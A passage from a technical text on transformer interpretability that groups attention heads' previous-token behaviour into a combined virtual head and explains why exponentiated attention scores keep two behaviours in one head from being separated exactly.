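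The expansion can accommodate the first of them by grouping terms. Let $P$ be the pattern in which every position attends only to the one before it, and let $c_h$ be the typical weight that head $h$ puts on the previous token. Write each head's pattern as $A^h = c_h P + R^h$, where $R^h$ is whatever remains. The tensor product distributes over this sum, so the heads' terms become

$$P \otimes W_U \Big( \sum_h c_h W_{OV}^h \Big) W_E + \sum_h R^h \otimes \big( W_U W_{OV}^h W_E \big) .$$

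The first term describes the shared behaviour as a single head. Its output-value matrix can have a higher rank than any real head's, so it can move more information. Bushnaq and colleagues found weak evidence that the model uses this extra capacity. The heads involved mostly read from different parts of the stream, overlapping no more than expected by chance.

The contributions of two pairs of pieces add up in a head's attention scores, but the attention weights depend on the exponentials of those scores. Suppose the previous-token pair and the punctuation pair each add 2 to the score of a comma just before the current token. Each pair alone would multiply the comma's weight relative to the other tokens by 7.4, and together they multiply it by 54.6. There is no exact rule for dividing the resulting attention between the two behaviours, so a path through that head cannot be divided between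 them the way the first layer's output can be divided between heads.
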